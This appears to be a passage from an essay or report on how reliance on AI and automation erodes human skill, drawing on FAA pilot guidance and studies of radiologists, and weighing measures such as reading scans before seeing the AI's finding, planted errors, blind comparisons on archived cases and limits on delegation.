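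The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) notes that pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing, and encourages airlines to let them occasionally hand-fly whole departures and arrivals, or even an entire flight. The captain decides when, based on factors such as the weather, the traffic and the crew's experience. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. An FAA rule, *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers*, requires airlines to train pilots in manual handling, but the guidance on hand-flying during ordinary flights is only advice.

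The FAA based this advice on accidents and incidents in which poor control of the aircraft's path played a part. These events show that the skill matters, but not that encouraging pilots to fly by hand preserves it. Showing that would require testing pilots from airlines with and without such a policy. The FAA's caution about quotas suggests that it had no reliable figure for how much practice a pilot needs.

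Hand-flying may not train the skill that fades fastest. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) describes tests of 16 experienced pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. According to *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015), the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the plane well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with cognitive tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. An FAA document that cites the study lists recognising failures among the skills that erode quickly without practice, and a checker needs that skill most.

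The aviation news service AIN (2014) reports that pilots who relied heavily on the computers and let their thoughts drift were more likely to have rusty cognitive skills. This suggests that people can stay sharp by closely following what the automation does, as well as by switching it off. Inside Science reports that Casner's team recommended extra practice in flight or in simulators, and mentions teaching pilots to monitor more actively as another option. Active monitoring has the advantage of letting the automation keep flying the plane. But as Bainbridge pointed out, even motivated people struggle to watch a display on which almost nothing happens.

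Hand-flying skills may also be less durable than Casner's results suggest. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on an approach flown by hand and grouped them by rank and by short or long routes, as a proxy for practice. Precision differed significantly between the groups, and the paper's explanation is that automation erodes fine-motor skills. But pilots of different ranks and routes differ in more than practice, so lack of practice may not explain the result.

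*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study funded by the FAA, compared three groups of eight pilots in simulators, one still flying, one away for 6 to 12 months and one away for 12 to 24 months. Knowledge of how the autopilot and flight computer work seemed to fade more than knowledge of basic flight control. A pilot who has forgotten how these systems interact will find it harder to notice when they are doing something wrong. Half of the pilots had trouble programming and verifying a holding pattern, regardless of how recently they had flown, so time away can't be the only cause. Lubold and colleagues recommend continual practice, but they didn't test whether it prevents the loss.

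### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

The radiologist can practise without giving up her tool if she writes down her own finding before opening the tool's. She then does the whole task herself and has an independent answer to compare with it. This helps her maintain both her skill at the task and her ability to check the tool, though the comparison alone can't show which answer is right when they differ.

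The general idea is called cognitive forcing. VietNamNet describes weaker forms of it, such as delaying the AI's suggestion or asking the doctor to justify accepting it. Neither ensures that the doctor thinks about the case, since she can read email during the delay or copy the justification from the tool. The 2026 writing experiment described earlier supports the stronger form, in which people commit to an answer before consulting the AI, but the researchers tested people only twenty minutes later.

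Keeping the ability to check mainly takes time. Suppose a full reading takes five minutes and signing a finding takes one. If the radiologist handles 50 scans a day and reads ten of them first, she spends 40 extra minutes. In the earlier invented example, ten independent answers a day let a user who was right 80% of the time notice the AI's decline in about sixteen days. Reading all 50 scans first would shorten this to three or four days but take more than three extra hours a day.

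People can also become less accurate if they get attached to answers they have written down. The radiologist would get 90 scans in 100 right instead of 95 if she stuck to her own answer in a random half of her disagreements with the tool. A hospital could prevent this by using the tool's finding unless she can point to something it missed, or a colleague who hasn't seen either finding agrees with her.

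### Planted errors

A hospital can slip known errors into people's work to test directly whether they still check it. For example, it could take an old scan on which a biopsy confirmed a tumour, add a false finding that the scan is clear, and put both in the radiologist's queue. If she signs off on the finding, the system alerts her at once. The scan has to come from the archive so a planted error she misses can't harm a current patient.

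In her first months with the tool, the radiologist caught 3 of the 5 errors it made in every 100 scans. At the same rate, she should catch about 12 of 20 planted errors, and she would catch 7 or fewer only about one time in fifty. If the hospital planted one error a day, it would have the result in four working weeks, without waiting for biopsies of current patients.

People's own impressions are a poor substitute for such a test. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) cite studies from 2024 and 2026 in which people who relied more on AI detected fewer of its errors but were no less confident. Planted errors may also keep people looking for errors by making them less rare. Whether this lasts for years is an open question, and practice at catching planted errors may not help people catch the unfamiliar ones that a new scanner causes. The FAA similarly warns that well-known,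 repetitive exercises in flying tests may not measure a pilot's true skill, and it recommends adding unexpected ones, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without the usual aids.

The test takes little time, but staff may feel that their employer is trying to trick them, especially if managers use the results to discipline people. It helps to tell staff in advance that there will be planted errors, but not where. Many clinicians share the concern behind the test. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI, though people with that fear may still object to being tested.

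Planted errors can also make people too suspicious. A radiologist who expects them may start rejecting correct findings, so the hospital should count those rejections too.

### Blind comparison on known cases

Someone who counts how often she disagrees with an AI can't tell from a change in that count whether she or the AI has changed. A hospital can find out by having a radiologist and the tool separately read the same archived scans, using cases where later tests established the correct answer. This measures the radiologist's skill at reading scans and shows her how it compares with the tool's accuracy.

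People seem to need such information. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2019 study of 157 first-year medical students working with virtual patients, in which 95% to 98% overestimated their performance. In a later study of 80 teams, diagnostic accuracy ranged from 23% to 74%, while confidence ranged from 71% to 86%. Team discussion narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Experience doesn't remove the problem either. Lubold and colleagues found that what pilots thought they had done could differ from what they had actually done.

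A useful comparison needs enough cases to distinguish a real decline from chance. If the radiologist's accuracy has fallen from 85% to 70%, she will usually score between 61 and 79 on 100 scans, which is clearly below her old level. On 25 scans, the same fall could easily be mistaken for bad luck. Reading 100 scans at five minutes each takes a little over eight hours, or about one working day a year. A fall from 85% to 80% would take several hundred scans to detect reliably.

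Testing on old scans can make the tool look more accurate than it is, particularly if its developers trained it on some of those scans. Old scans also can't show how the tool handles images from a scanner the hospital has just bought, so someone has to keep adding new cases as their results arrive.

Comparing people's scores with an AI tool's shows where they have lost skill but doesn't restore it. It may even encourage deference, because a radiologist who learns that she scores 85 and her tool 95 has more reason to follow it. The comparison is most useful for deciding how much practice she needs.

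### Tools that guide instead of answering

Some tools give hints and questions instead of finished answers, so the user still does the work. *Is AI making us dumber?* (Rosen, 2026) reports that such tools may help people keep their skills. The best experimental support comes from the Turkish school experiment, in which students whose AI tutor gave hints did about as well in the exam as students who had never had AI. Because that experiment studied learners, the case for using these tools with experienced people rests mostly on the idea that any real practice helps.

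A scan reader designed to guide the radiologist could prompt her to mark anything suspicious, then point her to one part of the lung for a second look, and show its own conclusion only after she has answered. VietNamNet describes a more modest design, in which a heat map shows the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's conclusion. The map is meant to make the doctor consider why the AI reached it.

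Wrong guidance can do harm by giving users bad reasons to believe an AI's answer, which an answer without an explanation doesn't do. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students' diagnoses less accurate than they were with no explanation. The students' confidence also stopped tracking whether they were right.

Guiding tools also take longer to use, which may defeat a hospital's purpose in buying them. And people can avoid them. A pupil who is tired of hints can open an ordinary chatbot in another tab. Letting users choose between a hint and an answer doesn't solve this, because those who overrate themselves may choose the answer when they need the practice. Tsim and colleagues propose sorting tasks by what the learner can already do and what AI can do, and reserving some tasks for human teachers. Nobody has tested their framework yet,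 and it depends on learners or teachers judging the learner's level correctly.

### Slowing the growth of reliance

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a learner who delegates more than a certain tipping share of her tasks eventually loses her skill. They suggest several interventions that would raise this share. The table shows solutions to their equations for a learner with a skill of 0.4 and an AI with a skill of 0.5, using the same constants as before.

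| Change to the model | Tipping share |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| She adjusts her reliance at a sixth of the speed | 31% |
| She cuts her reliance twice as fast when the AI does worse than she does | 24% |
| She treats each delegated task as having an extra loss of 0.05 | 32% |
| A teacher detects and penalises a fifth of the AI's work | 32% |

Lowering κ, the speed at which the learner responds to results, gives her time to improve before she delegates much more. But if she is less skilled than this AI, the tipping share can't rise above a third, however slowly she adjusts. A learner who is already better than the AI should cut her reliance quickly, so slow adjustment harms her.

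Huang and Vishnoi propose making learners cut their reliance faster when the AI does worse than they do. They show that this lets learners reach full skill from more starting points. But their equations imply that only learners who are better than the AI benefit. The learner in the table is not better than the AI, so its performance gives her no reason to cut back, and her tipping share stays at 24%.

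*A penalty for delegating.* Huang and Vishnoi next add a constant λ to the AI's loss when the learner decides how much to delegate. This could represent self-control, a reward for practice, or a few extra clicks before the AI answers. With λ at 0.05, she treats the AI's loss of 0.25 as 0.30, which makes delegating less attractive. The learner who started by delegating 30% of her tasks, and lost all her skill without λ, would now end with full skill.

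The penalty works in a similar way. When the teacher detects the AI's work, its loss counts as 0.5 instead of 0.25. Detecting a fifth of it raises the average loss to 0.30, the same as before. But the penalty lowers the score of good work because an AI did it, and real detectors also flag work that people did alone, which the model leaves out. A penalty also makes little sense for a hospital that wants its staff to use the tool.

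All of these measures make the learner do more tasks that the AI would currently do better, so the quality of the work drops at first. Her later work can make up for this only if practice can eventually make her better than the AI.

They do little for someone in the radiologist's position, with a skill of 0.85 and a tool at 0.95. Even a cost that cancelled the tool's advantage would raise her tipping share only from below 3% to about 8%, and she already signs most of its findings without a closer look. A fixed limit on delegation would protect her better, because she couldn't raise it in response to results. With the same constants, she could delegate at most 8% of her scans and stay at 0.85. If skill decayed a fortieth as fast, she could delegate 78%. Nobody has measured this rate for radiologists, so a hospital can't use the model to set the limit.

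### Practising on patients

If the radiologist switched off her tool and reported her own findings, she would misread 10 more scans in every 100. That is hard to justify when reading each scan before seeing the tool's result would give her the same practice and make the patient wait a few minutes longer at most.

Colonoscopy is harder, because a doctor can't search the bowel again a week later without repeating the whole procedure. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 25 patients in 100 without software and in 30 with it. On days without the software, 5 patients in 100 go home with an adenoma that would have been found with it. The software could instead run silently and show its boxes just before the doctor moves on from each stretch of bowel. This would take longer, but the doctor would still have to search first.

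When practice makes care worse, the patient bears the risk, while the benefit comes later and mostly to other people. Patients also accept some risk from trainees, but trainees usually have a supervisor who can step in, unlike a veteran practising alone. Patients should at least know about the arrangement and be free to refuse. The hospital should also choose cases in which a mistake would do little harm and someone could correct it.

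The FAA's advice to hand-fly in calm conditions follows a similar principle, but calm conditions don't prepare pilots for everything. In its 2022 guidance, the FAA notes that accident and incident reports show a pattern of manual flying errors in abnormal situations, related to weak cognitive skills. Airlines can have pilots practice those situations in a simulator without risking lives.

Practising on archived scans is even closer to the real work, because reading an old image is almost the same task as reading a new one. A hospital can choose how many rare tumours to include in the practice set and tell the radiologist immediately whether she was right. Recorded colonoscopy video lets doctors practise spotting abnormalities, but not steering the camera. Moral advice has no archive of right answers, so people can practise making judgements but can't score them.

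### Who should keep which skills

The FAA holds every airline pilot responsible for being fully able to fly by hand. This makes sense because a crew in flight can't wait for a specialist. A radiologist can usually wait an hour for a colleague's opinion, so a hospital could have a smaller group keep practicing reading images without the tool and let everyone else rely on it. The earlier calculation showed that a few good checkers can protect many users.

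To catch an AI's mistakes, doctors would have to be very skilled and would have to read each image before seeing the AI's suggestion. VietNamNet reports a mammography experiment in which doctors were shown wrong AI suggestions. The least experienced doctors read 20% of those images correctly, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%. Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced doctors misread more than half of those images.

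The group shouldn't give up the tool completely, because people who never use it may not learn how it fails. Rotating the job would spread the burden and keep more people in practice. But if skill fades within months of leaving the group, or takes months to rebuild, rotation could leave the hospital with nobody who is really good at reading unaided. All trainees should learn to read unaided, whatever their later role, or nobody will be able to replace the group's members when they retire.

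Some old skills aren't worth the effort of preserving. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they don't need to, because the technology can now deal with many of those complications. But this is one surgeon's recollection of a fear that didn't come true, and until the technology improved, patients who needed open surgery still had to have a surgeon who could do it.

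Chehade's example concerns a skill for fixing problems, which better technology can replace while people still recognise the problems. Losing the ability to recognise problems is more dangerous, because without it nobody knows when to call for help. A radiologist could let software measure tumours for the rest of her career and lose little that matters. She has more reason to keep practising searching unmarked scans, since that is how she would find a tumour that a tool had missed.
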